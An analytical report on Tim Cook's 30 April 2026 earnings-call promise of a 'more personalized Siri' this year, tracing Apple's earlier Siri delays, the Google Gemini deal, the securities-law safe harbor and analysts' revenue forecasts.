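# Tim Cook's remarks on the Siri timeline in Apple's earnings call of 30 April 2026

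## What Apple had promised about Siri before the call

Siri is the voice assistant on Apple's iPhones, iPads and Macs. In June 2024 Apple announced a far more capable version, which it came to call a "more personalized Siri", but failed to deliver it on time. In the summer of 2025 it began giving 2026 as the new date. On 30 April 2026 Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, told financial analysts that this version was coming "this year" and that AI was an essential part of Apple's devices, not a standalone feature. How much an investor could rely on his remark about the date depends a good deal on Apple's record of earlier promises.

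Cook spoke on an earnings call, the telephone conference that a listed company holds after publishing each quarter's results. This one covered Apple's fiscal second quarter of 2026 (the March quarter), the three months to 28 March. *This is Tim* (Snell, 2026), a transcript of the call three months earlier, shows the usual format, in which Cook and the finance chief, Kevan Parekh, read prepared remarks and then analysts from banks and research firms ask questions. Anyone can listen to the calls, and Apple (2025) announced a live stream of its October call and a replay for about two weeks afterwards.

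On its earnings calls, Apple forecasts revenue and margins only one quarter ahead, and Cook declined in January to look any further. Saying that a product will arrive within the calendar year is therefore a much longer-range forecast than any Apple gives for sales. On the calls of July 2025, October 2025 and January 2026, Cook gave the Siri date in his opening statement rather than in reply to a question, so Apple had presumably settled the wording beforehand.

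### The assistant Apple announced in June 2024

Apple announced the new Siri on 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its yearly conference for software developers. It was part of Apple Intelligence, Apple's name for the AI features in its operating systems. Apple (2024) described a system that combines generative models, the kind of AI that produces text and images, with what the device knows about its owner. Most of the features were modest, such as tools that rewrite or summarise text, a ranking of urgent emails, and custom emoji. Many of the models run on the device itself. Harder requests go to Private Cloud Compute, a set of servers with Apple's own chips, which Apple says it designed never to retain the user's data. Apple Intelligence required newer hardware, and the only iPhones at the time that could run it were the 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max.

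Apple promised three abilities for Siri. The assistant could use personal context to answer "When is Mom's flight landing?" by finding the flight details on the phone and checking them against live tracking. It could use awareness of the screen to add a new address that a friend had just texted to that friend's contact card. It could also carry out hundreds of actions inside apps from Apple and other companies, such as sending Saturday's barbecue photos to a named person.

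Some requests need all three. Suppose the user's brother sends a message asking when to be at the airport, and the user, with that message on the screen, says, "Tell him when Mom's flight lands." Siri has to read the screen to work out who "him" is, use the booking in the user's mail to look up the arrival time, and write and send a message. If each part worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole request would succeed only about 73% of the time, because a mistake in any part spoils the result.

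Apple's release was unclear about whether these abilities already existed. The main text described them in the future tense ("Siri will be able to"), but a picture caption on the same page described Siri as able to take the new actions "now". Apple also promised a first version of Apple Intelligence that autumn and said "some features" would follow "over the course of the next year", without listing them.

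### From "the coming year" to "next year"

An Apple spokeswoman announced the delay on 7 March 2025 in a statement to the blogger John Gruber, saying the work was taking "longer than we thought" (Daring Fireball, *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, 2025). A week later, *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes* (Willison, 2025) quoted a Bloomberg report of internal meetings at which the head of the Siri group told staff that the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time. Apple also moved Siri from its AI chief, John Giannandrea, to Mike Rockwell, who had run development of the Vision Pro headset (MacRumors, *Tim Cook*, 2025).

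By then Apple had spent months advertising the missing features with the iPhone 16, and buyers sued. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Apple agreed in December 2025 to settle the consumer class action without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement was for $250 million, according to Washington Examiner's *Apple reaches $250 million settlement with customers over AI capabilities* (2026). Miller's *Apple Siri settlement* (2026) says a judge approved the deal in July 2026, but AARP's *How to Claim Up to $95 From Apple’s $250 Million Settlement* still described final approval as pending after claims had opened. Levine's *Apple Intelligence Settlement* (2026) gives 21 December 2026 as the last day to claim. A shareholder, Eric Tucker, filed a separate suit in June 2025. MacTech's *Apple to pay $250 million to settle class action lawsuit* (2026) says he alleged that false statements about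 Siri had hurt the share price.

Cook first took analysts' questions about the delay on 1 May 2025, when Richard Kramer of Arete Research asked whether the cause was Apple's organisation, its old software or its research spending. Cook chose none of these and said the features needed more time to meet Apple's quality bar. "There's not a lot of other reason for it", he said, in the exchange reproduced in 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook addresses Apple’s delay of personalized Siri features*. He gave no release date. His explanation is consistent with the leaked success rates but doesn't explain why they were low.

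At WWDC that June, Apple's software chief, Craig Federighi, again said only that the work had needed more time. Liedtke (2025) reported in *Apple admits it’s not ready to roll out Siri AI* that the company gave no precise timetable but indicated that nothing would come before 2026. Cook named 2026 on the next two earnings calls, in July and October. *This is Tim* (Snell, 2025) gives his July wording, and 9to5Mac's *Tim Cook provides update on next-gen Siri development*, which called the update "vague", gives his October wording.

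| Date | Wording | Implied deadline |
|---|---|---|
| 10 June 2024 | Apple: some features "over the course of the next year" | About June 2025 |
| 7 March 2025 | Apple: "we anticipate rolling them out in the coming year" | March 2026, or the end of 2026 |
| 1 May 2025 | Cook: "we need more time to complete our work" | None |
| 31 July 2025 | Cook: "we expect to release these features next year" | 31 December 2026 |
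| 30 October 2025 | Cook: "we expect to release it next year" | 31 December 2026 |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | Press reports, not Apple: in the iOS 26.4 update | March or April 2026 |

Apple's March 2025 phrase "in the coming year" could mean either by March 2026 or at any time during the calendar year 2026. Cook's "next year" confirmed the second meaning, which gave Apple until the end of 2026 to fulfil its promise.

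The spring date in the last row came from the press. Apple releases a new version of iOS, the iPhone's operating system, each September and adds to it through numbered updates. iOS 26 appeared in September 2025, and iOS 26.4 was due the following spring. In October 2025, 9to5Mac wrote that Apple was reportedly aiming to put the new Siri into that update, and mentioned a Bloomberg report that people testing it inside Apple had concerns about how it performed. Other outlets did not clearly separate what was reported from what Apple had promised. Çelebi (2025), in *Tim Cook says Siri’s delayed AI upgrade is finally on track*, set Cook's "good progress" beside a launch in spring 2026, "likely with an iOS 26.4 update", and a hurried reader could easily have thought that Cook had named the season, when he had named only the year.

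### The agreement with Google

On 12 January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year collaboration in a joint statement (Google, 2026). Apple would base the next generation of its Apple Foundation Models, the AI models behind Apple Intelligence, on Google's Gemini models and cloud technology. The new Apple models would help power future features, "including a more personalized Siri coming this year". Apple said it had chosen Google's technology after careful evaluation because it was the most capable foundation available, and that Apple Intelligence would continue to run on Apple's devices and in Private Cloud Compute.

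The statement changed "next year" to "this year", but the deadline stayed the same. Some still hoped for a spring release, and Android Authority (2026) wrote that a Gemini-powered Siri could debut in iOS 26.4.

Cook repeated the sentence about Siri on the call of 29 January, and analysts then asked several questions about Google. Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked how Apple had reached the decision and whether it would share in revenue as it does from Google search. Cook answered the first part in nearly the same words as the joint statement and declined to release any terms. Krish Sankar of TD Cowen asked how Apple's models would differ from those of outside suppliers. Cook told him to think of the personalized Siri as "a collaboration" and said Apple would continue to do "some of our own stuff" independently. Samik Chatterjee of JP Morgan asked whether the deal changed Apple's plans for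 its own servers, and Parekh declined to discuss the arrangement.

Apple had just reported more than 2.5 billion devices in active use, but Apple Intelligence runs only on the newer ones. Kramer asked what share could use it, a question that bears on how many devices any new Siri could reach. Parekh would say only that the number was growing.

Oreskovic (2026), in *Apple's blowout Q1 results*, called such replies "canned nonanswers" and wrote that observers widely took the Google deal as an admission that Apple was struggling to build its own models. The first criticism is hard to dispute, given how closely Cook kept to the published text. But the analysts did not press very hard either, since nobody in Snell's transcript asks Cook which month the new Siri would arrive.

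### Why iOS 26.4 came without the new Siri

Less than two weeks later, on 11 February, Gurman reported for Bloomberg in *Apple’s latest attempt to launch new Siri hit snags* that Apple had planned internally to release the features in iOS 26.4 in March 2026. Apple had kept that goal as late as January but was now working to spread the features over later versions. Some might come in iOS 26.5, due in May, and others only in iOS 27, due in September.

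The report attributed the change to problems found in testing. Siri sometimes failed to process requests properly or took too long over them. It cut off people who spoke quickly. It also sometimes passed questions to OpenAI's ChatGPT, which Apple had already connected to Siri, when Apple's own technology should have been able to answer them. Of the three abilities Apple had announced in 2024, the use of personal data was the most likely to be delayed. Test versions of iOS 26.5 contained a switch that let employees turn it on as a "preview", which suggested to Gurman that Apple was considering releasing it with a warning. The most advanced actions inside apps were also behind schedule, including the ability to find an image, edit it and send it to someone with a single command.

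Gurman also gave some reasons for the difficulty. Apple had rebuilt Siri on an entirely new architecture and was adding Google's technology to the underlying models. Its strict approach to privacy may have slowed the personal-data features. Apple was meanwhile developing a second, larger overhaul for iOS 27, a Siri that behaves more like a chatbot and relies on a more advanced Gemini model running on Google's servers. A phrase like "a more personalized Siri" could therefore refer to the release of either project.

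Apple declined to comment to Bloomberg but told CNBC that the new Siri was "still on track to launch in 2026", as quoted by Cult of Mac. This did not contradict Bloomberg's report, which had described a slip from March to later in the same year. Apple had never publicly promised March. Cult of Mac similarly observed that Apple was technically keeping to a very broad timeline.

Apple's shares fell 5% on Thursday 12 February. The heise online article *Apple comments on renewed Siri delay* linked the fall to both Bloomberg's Siri report and a US regulator's complaints about Apple News that surfaced at the same time, so the drop is a poor measure of how investors reacted to a Siri delay of a few months. The shares had still been up about 1% for the day on Wednesday afternoon, after Bloomberg's report came out.

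The evidence on the causes comes from one news organisation, Bloomberg, and its unnamed sources. Bloomberg Law's *Apple Postpones Smart Home Display Launch as It Waits for New AI* (2026) is consistent with that evidence. It reports that in March Apple put off a home display until later in the year because the device depended on the new Siri. But the story comes from the same newsroom and also cites unnamed people, so it is hardly independent confirmation. The central prediction was correct, as iOS 26.4 arrived without the features. The account of what went wrong in testing is detailed and plausible, and Apple neither confirmed nor denied it.

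Google made the last statement about the new Siri before the April call. On 22 April Thomas Kurian, who runs Google's cloud business, told a conference in Las Vegas that Gemini technology would help power a more personalized Siri "coming later this year". This was a confirmation, as MacRumors' *Google Confirms Gemini-Powered Siri Coming Later This Year* (2026) reported, but it was no more exact than what Apple had said in January. Kurian also described Google as Apple's "preferred cloud provider", a phrase that the joint statement did not use. By then Hall (2026), in *Google teases Gemini-powered Siri upgrade during Cloud Next keynote*, no longer expected a spring release, and instead expected Apple to show the new Siri at WWDC on 8 June and release it with iOS 27 in September.

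## What Cook said on 30 April 2026

Apple held its earnings call for the March quarter eight days after Kurian spoke in Las Vegas. The call began at 2 p.m. Pacific time on Thursday 30 April, according to Apple's results release (2026), which was 5 a.m. on Friday 1 May in Beijing. Much of the coverage, including a summary by Dolphin Research (2026), carries the later date, so people often place Cook's remarks in May. Apple's spring call in 2025 did take place on 1 May, which adds to the confusion.

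Apple had just reported its best March quarter ever, although it had not yet released the new Siri. Revenue rose 17% from a year earlier to $111.2 billion, and iPhone revenue rose 22% to $57 billion.

The call was also the first since Apple announced Cook's successor (iDrop News, *One Last Record for the Road*, 2026). Earlier in April, Apple (2026) had announced that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would become chief executive on 1 September and that Cook would become executive chairman of the board. On the call, Ternus briefly praised Apple's plans for future products but declined to describe them, and he took no questions. Cook would run Apple for only four of the eight months left in 2026, so if the new Siri came with the September version of iOS, as the press expected, Ternus would have to deliver what Cook had promised.

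### The AI passage in the prepared remarks

Snell (2026), in *This is Tim (and John and Kevan)*, gives a full transcript of the call. In his opening statement, Cook went through Apple's products one by one and mentioned AI early. He said that the newest iPhone chips greatly improved AI performance, and he called the Mac "the best platform for AI" because it can run advanced models without sending data to a server. The main passage on Apple Intelligence came later, at the end of his remarks on watches and headphones. Cook mentioned that AirPods use Apple Intelligence to translate conversations live, then turned to Apple's other AI features. The passage was short, and MacRumors' *Apple Reports Record-Breaking 2Q 2026 Results* (2026), a minute-by-minute record, shows him still discussing watches and AirPods at 2:15 and services by 2:17.

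Cook first spoke of "dozens of powerful capabilities" that customers already had and named two: visual intelligence, which answers questions about what is in the camera's view, and Clean Up, which removes unwanted objects from photos. He then said one sentence about Siri: "we look forward to bringing a more personalized Siri to users coming this year".

He went straight on to what he said sets Apple apart. Apple builds its AI into the core of its operating systems and runs it on chips it designs, which he said makes it "fast, personal, and private". He contrasted "AI as a standalone feature" with Apple's approach, "AI as an essential intuitive part of the experience across our devices". He cited years of work on the Neural Engine, the part of Apple's chips that handles AI calculations, and on processing data on the device, which he said respects users' privacy. The transcripts from Stock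 Alarm (2026) and JBizNews' *Full Transcript* (2026) give the Siri and "essential" sentences in the same words, so the wording is secure, although Stock Alarm misprints the quarter's earnings per share as $2.10 instead of $2.01.

The "essential" sentence comes two sentences after the one about Siri, but it is in the present tense and refers to Apple Intelligence as it stood that day, meaning features such as live translation and Clean Up. Someone who reads the two remarks side by side in a news summary could easily conclude, wrongly, that Cook had called the new Siri essential. His contrast reads more like a defence of Apple's general approach, in which many small features inside the camera, the photo library and the headphones matter more than a separate chatbot. But Siri is Apple's most visible AI product, and the improved version was still missing. Cook also gave no measure of "essential",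 such as how many people used Apple Intelligence or how often.

Cook ended the passage with a different claim, that developers and researchers were increasingly choosing Apple's products for agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks on its own. He concluded that Apple's platforms were "the best place to experience AI". This claim is largely about Macs as computers on which other companies build and run their AI. Parekh later gave the example of Perplexity, an AI company that uses Macs to build assistants for businesses.

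Cook had firmer evidence for this than for anything else in the passage. When Eric Woodring of Morgan Stanley asked about shortages, Cook replied that customers had recognised two desktop computers, the Mac mini and the Mac Studio, as good machines for AI sooner than Apple had predicted. He said supply might take several months to catch up. Apple's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its quarterly report to the US securities regulator, attributes the quarter's 6% growth in Mac sales to laptops, so the sales figures did not yet show this demand. The shortage may have hidden some of it, because Apple cannot record a sale of a computer it has not yet made. Either way, people who buy a Mac mini to run another company's AI agents are not buying it for Siri.

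After the AI passage, Cook covered services, shops, recycling and American manufacturing. About five minutes later, he closed by looking ahead to WWDC in June, promising "AI advancements" and new software and developer tools. He did not mention Siri again or say that Apple would show the new assistant at the conference, though many listeners probably guessed that it would.

### What the Siri sentence committed Apple to

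Cook's sentence about Siri nearly repeated the January joint statement with Google. His slightly awkward "to users coming this year" looks like the statement's "coming this year" with "to users" inserted before it. MacRumors quoted the "essential" sentence in its live coverage but left out the Siri sentence.

There were some small differences. Cook's prepared remarks did not mention Google. The added words "to users" suggest an actual release rather than a demonstration on stage, but "we look forward to bringing" is a little weaker than "we expect to release", the wording Cook had used in July and October 2025. These differences are too small to support much of a conclusion. More importantly, Apple had less time left to deliver "this year", with 245 days remaining on 30 April compared with 353 on 12 January.

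By "this year", Cook must have meant calendar year 2026, because his earlier promises would otherwise conflict. Apple's accounting year ends on the last Saturday of September, so using it would have made the deadline for Siri 26 September 2026. Cook had used the accounting year earlier on the same call, when he said that "the first half of this year", meaning October to March, was very strong. But when he promised Siri for "next year" on 30 October 2025, accounting year 2026 had already begun. If he had meant accounting years, he would have promised Siri for 2027 in October and for 2026 in January. The calendar year also fits Apple's statement in February that the new Siri would launch in 2026.

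The deadline was therefore still the end of December, and Cook left almost everything else open.

| Question | Cook's words | Outcomes that would fit them |
|---|---|---|
| When? | "this year" | Any month from May to December |
| In which software? | Nothing | An update to iOS 26, or iOS 27 |
| With which features? | "more personalized" | One, two or all three of the abilities announced in 2024 |
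| On which devices? | Nothing | Only the newest iPhones, or everything that runs Apple Intelligence |
| In which languages and countries? | Nothing | American English only, or most of the world |
| In what condition? | "to users" | A finished product, or a beta (a test version) open to the public |

Cook's sentence would have been true if Apple had released only the personal-data feature in May, in American English and labelled as a preview, or if it had released a complete and polished assistant worldwide on 30 December.

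The difference matters to investors because Apple's sales are usually highest from October to December, when people buy presents. A good assistant released in September could influence those purchases, while one released at the end of December would come too late for nearly all of them. An analyst could not work out from Cook's date which quarter's sales forecast to change, if any.

Cook's statement still had some value, because he repeated the 2026 date to the analysts who value Apple despite reports of trouble in testing. He would plainly have been wrong if Apple had released none of the new Siri by the end of 2026, but it is hard to think of any other result that would have contradicted him.

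### How US law treats a forecast of this kind

Before Cook spoke, Apple's director of investor relations, Suhasini Chandramouli, warned that the call would include forward-looking statements, according to Stock Alarm's transcript. She said that actual results might differ materially and that Apple accepted no obligation to update the statements. She referred listeners to Apple's regulatory filings for the risks.

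A forward-looking statement is, roughly, a statement about the future. The definition in the U.S. Code expressly includes management's plans for a company's products and services, so the Siri sentence fits it. Congress added a "safe harbor" for such statements in 1995 to limit private lawsuits over forecasts that turn out wrong. A company is protected either if it identifies the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong, or if the investor who sues cannot prove that the speaker actually knew the statement was false or misleading. For a spoken forecast, the company may refer listeners to a written document for the detailed warnings, as Chandramouli did.

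The safe harbor also creates no duty to update a forecast. If Apple had learned in July that Siri would be delayed until 2027, this law would not by itself have required the company to tell anyone. A shareholder who sued over the April sentence would have had to show both that Apple's warnings were inadequate and that Cook knew when he spoke that a 2026 release would not happen. Nothing in the public record suggests that he knew this.

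Apple and the shareholders suing it over its earlier promises were already disputing what the company knew and when. Apple asked the court to dismiss the case on 25 February 2026, according to the shareholders' law firm, Kessler Topaz. Apple argued that there was no proof it knew in June 2024 that the features would take longer than expected, according to a Reuters report quoted by 9to5Mac. The pending case gave Apple good reason to keep Cook to wording it had already published, although nobody at the company has given this as the reason.

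The safe harbor would not obviously cover the "essential" sentence, because Cook was describing the present. But the claim that AI is an essential part of "the experience" is so general that an investor would struggle to prove it false.

### What analysts asked about AI

Eight analysts asked two questions each. Most were about chip shortages, the rising price of memory, profit margins and particular products or markets. Three were about AI, and nobody asked about Siri by name.

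Ben Reitzes of Melius Research asked about talk of an "agentic smartphone", a phrase he admitted he did not understand, and whether AI agents would lead to products with an entirely new shape. Cook declined to answer, saying that Apple does not discuss its future plans, and added that he was thrilled with the iPhone's 22% growth.

Wamsi Mohan of Bank of America asked which parts of the AI "stack" Apple would build itself and which it would leave to partners. The stack is the layers an AI product needs, from chips and data centres through models to apps. Mohan also asked where Apple would invest most over the next several years, and whether this was connected to a change in financial policy announced on the call. Since 2018 Apple had aimed to reduce its cash until it roughly equalled its debt, and Parekh had just dropped that as a formal target. A company planning to build many data centres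 might want to keep more cash.

Cook answered that Apple was "clearly investing more", in both products and services, and told Mohan to look at research and development. He did not say which layers Apple would build, and neither he nor Parekh addressed the point about cash. Parekh brought the answer back to AI, calling it a "really important investment area" and saying the spending came on top of what Apple normally puts into its products. SiliconANGLE's *Apple beats estimates on strong iPhone sales as CEO transition looms large* (2026) reported that Cook had attributed the higher spending partly to AI's potential, but he does not mention AI in his answer in Snell's transcript.

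Apple's accounts support Cook's research figures. The company spent $11.4 billion on research and development in the quarter, 34% more than a year earlier and twice the growth rate of revenue. Apple attributes the increase mainly to infrastructure and staff and does not say how much of it went to AI. Its payments for property and equipment fell from $6.0 billion to $4.3 billion over the first half of the accounting year, so it was evidently not spending heavily on new data centres of its own. It may have been renting more computing power from others, which would appear as an expense, but the filing gives too little detail about infrastructure costs to tell.

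Samik Chatterjee of JP Morgan came closest to asking about Siri. He asked how Apple was balancing its work with Google against developing its own models, and whether it needed to invest more to do both. Cook repeated that spending was rising, and said that the collaboration with Google was "going well" and that he was happy with Apple's independent work too. His answer was the only news on the call about the technology behind the new Siri, but he gave no milestone that would let an outsider check this progress.

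AI came up again when Amit Daryanani of Evercore asked what was driving iPhone sales. Cook listed the design, performance, durability, camera and Center Stage (a feature of the front camera), followed by Apple Intelligence, which he said was "integrated across the platform". He did not rank these reasons, but Apple Intelligence, which he had called essential half an hour earlier, came late in the list.

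Nobody asked which month the new Siri would ship, or whether all the features promised in 2024 would arrive together. The analysts may have thought it pointless after the reply Reitzes had received, with WWDC less than six weeks away. They also had more urgent questions, because Cook had warned that memory would cost significantly more in the June quarter and that the effect would grow after that. Those costs would affect Apple's profits whether or not the new Siri came out on time.

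## Analysts who expected the new Siri to drive growth

Cook gave a year for the new Siri but no estimate of its financial value, so analysts who liked its prospects had to make their own. Between the call and WWDC on 8 June, analysts at Wedbush Securities, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and the investment firm Deepwater argued that better AI could raise Apple's sales, its share price or both. Most of their notes covered the whole quarter or Apple's AI plans in general, so they are poor evidence of how anyone reacted to Cook's one sentence about Siri.

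### The upgrade argument

Just after the call, Bank of America argued in a note summarised by AppleInsider that Apple could grow without winning customers from Android. Only some owners of Apple's more than 2.5 billion active devices replace them each year, and Apple could sell more if Apple Intelligence and Siri persuaded more of them to do so.

The 2.5 billion figure includes Macs and other devices as well as phones, according to 9to5Mac, and many people own several. For iPhones alone, Bank of America's estimate for 2026 was about 1.5 billion, according to Miami Herald's *Apple's next AI test may not be Siri*. Sales depend heavily on existing owners, who made up 87% of US iPhone buyers in the March quarter, according to research by CIRP reported in MacRumors' *iPhone Loyalty Rate Climbs to 87% as Switching to Android Slows* (2026). They also upgrade slowly, as people worldwide now keep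 a smartphone for nearly four years, according to an estimate cited in MacDailyNews' *Nearly 1 in 4 active smartphones is an Apple iPhone* (2026).

A better Siri could shorten that wait because most iPhones in use cannot run Apple Intelligence. Counterpoint Research's *Apple Has Shipped Over 450 million Apple Intelligence-Capable iPhones* (2026) gives the total shipped by the end of March, which would leave about 70% of 1.5 billion iPhones unable to run it. *Apple’s AI-powered Siri faces adoption hurdles from aging iPhone base* (Cygnus, 2026) reports a lower estimate from Morgan Stanley of more than 850 million incompatible phones, which is still well over half.

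Analysts had made this argument before. In July 2024 Bank of America raised its price target for Apple (the share price an analyst expects, usually within twelve months) because it expected ageing phones and new AI features to set off several years of upgrades, Fortune (2024) reported. A Morgan Stanley survey found that prospective buyers wanted an upgraded Siri more than any other AI feature, and after Apple delayed Siri the bank cut its 2025 forecast to 230 million iPhones, according to Stocktwits' *Apple Analyst Says iPhone Growth May Stall*. Apple shipped about 248 million that year, by the industry estimate in Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley sees major upside for Apple stock ahead of WWDC* (2026), so buyers evidently cared less about the missing Siri than the survey had suggested. Optimists could still argue that a good Siri would bring more upgrades, but that is hard to test until Apple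 releases one.

### What a one-point rise in upgrades would be worth

A small change in owners' habits would have a large effect on sales. The calculation below uses Bank of America's count of iPhones and the average analyst forecasts for Apple's 2026 fiscal year given in *Apple earnings preview* (Otto, 2026).

| Quantity | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| iPhones in use | 1.5 billion | Assumption, from Bank of America's estimate |
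| Rise in the yearly upgrade rate | 1 percentage point | Assumption, chosen for illustration |
| Extra iPhones sold in a year | 15 million | 1.5 billion × 0.01 |
| Average revenue per iPhone | $974 | Assumption, from forecasts of $251.2 billion and 258 million iPhones |
| Extra revenue in a year | $14.6 billion | 15 million × $974 |

Fifteen million phones would be nearly 6% of a year's sales. The price assumption matters little, since the extra revenue would still be $13.9 billion at the average wholesale price of $927 in TechInsights' *Apple Q1 2026* (2026).

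The upgrade rate is harder to estimate. It would be about 17% if all 258 million buyers already owned an iPhone, but it must be somewhat lower because some buyers come from Android. Raising it from 17% to 18% may be harder than it sounds, because the 1.5 billion presumably includes many second-hand phones whose users rarely buy new ones, so the extra purchases would have to come from a smaller group. An owner who buys in 2027 instead of 2028 only moves a sale from one year to the other. Sales would rise year after year only if owners kept replacing their phones sooner.

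### Munster's conditional forecast

Gene Munster of Deepwater said his optimism depended on whether the new Siri succeeded. He thought Apple's forecast of 14% to 17% revenue growth for the June quarter was strong enough to lift the shares by nearly 10%, but they rose about 4%. He believed investors feared that a "supercycle", an unusually large wave of iPhone upgrades, was about to end.

Wall Street analysts expected iPhone growth to fall from an average of about 20% in recent quarters to around 5% in 2027, according to AppleInsider. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence, starting with new Siri, can drive incremental revenue in 2027* (2026), which reproduces much of Munster's post, puts the forecast at 6% for fiscal 2027. Munster wrote that the forecast would "prove too low" if Apple could show that personalized AI gave people new uses for an iPhone. Otherwise, he expected growth of around 6%.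 By the calculation above, a one-point rise in the upgrade rate would roughly double that growth.

Munster therefore thought the new Siri could raise sales and had almost no potential to lower them, because failure would leave Apple where analysts already expected it to be. He saw more risk for the share price. *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC* (Nolan, 2026) reported that, before the conference, he called it the most important WWDC in the event's 43-year history and said that a disappointing Siri would probably make investors even less patient. He also noted that Apple had worked on these features for more than two years and had now "shifted the focus to 'this year'", so he did have the promised date in mind.

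He thought the upgrades would continue because a large part of the installed base had not yet bought a new phone in this cycle. That is plausible, because many iPhones could not run Apple Intelligence. But the upgrades so far had come without the new Siri. iPhone J.D.'s *Apple 2026 fiscal third quarter* (2026) reports that iPhone revenue rose another 22% in the June quarter, still before Apple released the new Siri.

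### Wedbush's $15 billion a year

Wedbush was the most enthusiastic of the four firms, though its note of 1 May dealt mainly with iPhone 17 sales and Apple's June forecast. MT Newswires' *Apple's iPhone Supercycle, Strong Outlook Drive Momentum, Wedbush Says* (2026) reports that Wedbush's analysts called WWDC "highly consequential" and expected news about the personalized Siri and the work with Gemini at the event. They kept their price target at $350. Their forecast of Apple's 2026 earnings, $8.64 a share, was two cents below the average forecast, so they did not expect AI to bring unusual profits that year.

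On 8 May Wedbush raised its price target for Apple to $400, the highest any firm had set, according to AppleInsider (2026). Apple had still not released the new Siri. Wedbush based the increase largely on AI, and AppleInsider highlighted the news that iOS 27 would let people choose among several AI models. *Dan Ives Says Apple Is A ‘Sleeping Tech Giant’ In AI* (Jain, 2026) quotes a post by Daniel Ives, who leads Wedbush's technology research. Ives estimated that roughly 20% of the world's population would use AI through an Apple device "over the coming years", and called WWDC, Apple's annual developer conference, "key".

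A fifth of the world's population is about 1.6 billion people, close to the number of iPhones in use. Ives was in effect assuming that nearly everyone with an iPhone would use AI on it. That is plausible if using ChatGPT on an old phone counts, but much less so if he meant Apple's own AI, which fewer than a third of those phones could run.

Wedbush expected Apple to earn an extra $15 billion a year by charging for advanced AI features and more cloud storage, according to MacDailyNews' *Wedbush raises Apple price target to $400* (2026). Spread over 1.6 billion people, that is about $9 each per year. Apple keeps about 77 cents of each dollar of services revenue after direct costs, compared with 39 cents for products, so $15 billion from services would bring in as much gross profit as roughly $30 billion from devices. But processing AI requests on servers costs money, so an AI service might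 well earn less than Apple's usual services margin.

Wedbush also expected a major iPhone redesign in 2027, the iPhone's twentieth anniversary, and saw it as another reason for people to upgrade. If sales did jump that year, it would be hard to tell how much of the increase came from Siri and how much from the redesign.

### Bank of America's case for Siri as an agent

Wamsi Mohan's note for Bank of America after the call was much milder. He raised his price target by $5 to $330 and called Apple an "eventual winner on AI at the edge", meaning AI that runs on people's own devices (Miami Herald, *Bank of America resets Apple stock price target on AI update*, 2026). The bank saw potential gains from an AI-powered Siri, but also from a foldable iPhone and payouts to shareholders (Miami Herald, *Bank of America raises Apple stock price target to $330*).

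On 26 May Mohan went much further, setting a target of $380 and arguing that when AI acts on a person's behalf, the company controlling the phone could profit more than the company with the best AI model. A chatbot can recommend a restaurant, but an agent also has to check the calendar, book a table, text a friend and pay, which requires access to apps, messages and a means of payment. The iPhone already controls all of these. On this view, Apple's reliance on Google would be less of a weakness.

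Mohan estimated that such a Siri could add $15 billion to $30 billion of revenue in fiscal 2030, or $40 billion to $65 billion if things went very well. Most of the lower estimate would come from a possible subscription, with 50 to 75 million people paying $15 a month, or about $9 billion to $14 billion a year. Another $2 billion to $6 billion would come from a commission of 1% to 2% on $200 billion to $300 billion of purchases made through Siri. The rest would come from payment fees, advertising, extra storage and AI companies paying for placement. He then deducted 20% to 30% for overlap between these sources, according to Wallstreetcn's *Is AI Agent Apple's Big Opportunity?* (2026).

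The six sources of revenue don't include iPhone sales, so revenue from any extra upgrades would be additional. But even $30 billion is only about 7% of Apple's $416 billion revenue in fiscal 2025, and Nayar (2026), in *Apple’s WWDC 2026 ‘Key Catalyst’ For AAPL Stock, Will Decide AI Positioning*, thought it "paltry" compared with iPhone sales.

Nearly all of the $50 increase in Mohan's target came from his view that investors should pay more for each dollar of Apple's profit, rather than from a higher profit forecast for 2027. He valued Apple at 37 times its expected 2027 earnings of $10.29 a share, up from 32 times. At the old multiple, the same earnings give $329, almost exactly his previous target.

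Mohan warned that after years of disappointment with Siri, people might already have formed the habit of asking ChatGPT or Gemini. App makers would also have to let Siri operate their apps, and they might hesitate if they thought Apple would take a commission. He thought a strong agent would need a phone with at least 16 gigabytes of memory, and more likely 24, while the best iPhone 17 models had 12. This would give people a powerful reason to upgrade, but Apple did not yet sell a phone with enough memory.

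Costs could also offset some of the revenue. In Mohan's base case, about 1.36 billion people would make ten AI requests a day on their iPhones by 2030, and servers would handle nearly half the processing. Only around one in twenty of those people would pay for the subscription, so Apple would have to cover the cost of everyone else's requests from other income or from the price of the phone.

### Morgan Stanley on WWDC and the share price

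Morgan Stanley had also raised its target after the call, from $315 to $330, but its reasons were services and profit margins. The Miami Herald's *Morgan Stanley raises Apple stock price target after earnings* (2026) shows that the bank kept its multiple at 32 and raised its profit forecasts. Before WWDC, the bank said that AI had so far been "effectively irrelevant to the story" of Apple's performance.

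Its analysts nonetheless called the conference a "clear catalyst" that could make investors see Apple as an "AI Winner". They gave a 65% probability to a base case in which Apple showed meaningful improvements and a clearer timetable. In that case, the shares, which closed at $310.26 on 3 June, might eventually reach $365 to $385, or $440 if Apple exceeded expectations. They thought this would be easier because investors had been let down after WWDC 2024 and no longer expected much.

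This forecast was more about investors' opinions than iPhone sales. Nayar reports that Morgan Stanley compared the possible gain with Apple's 20-point outperformance after WWDC 2024, where Apple first announced the new Siri. A convincing presentation had evidently been enough to raise the shares once, so the bank could be right about the share price in June even if the new Siri later did not increase sales.

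### Which premises the call supported

The optimists' best evidence from the call was the number of devices. In Snell's transcript, Parekh, not Cook, gave the figure of more than 2.5 billion and said that the number of iPhones in use was at a record. Both men said that more iPhone owners had upgraded than in any previous March quarter. The upgrade record helps the optimists' argument less than it seems to, because someone who has just bought an iPhone 17 can already run Apple Intelligence and has little reason to buy another phone for Siri.

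Cook gave a timeline for the new Siri, and his description of Apple Intelligence as "powered by Apple Silicon" fits the idea that better AI needs newer phones. But he did not say that the new Siri would lead anyone to replace a phone sooner.

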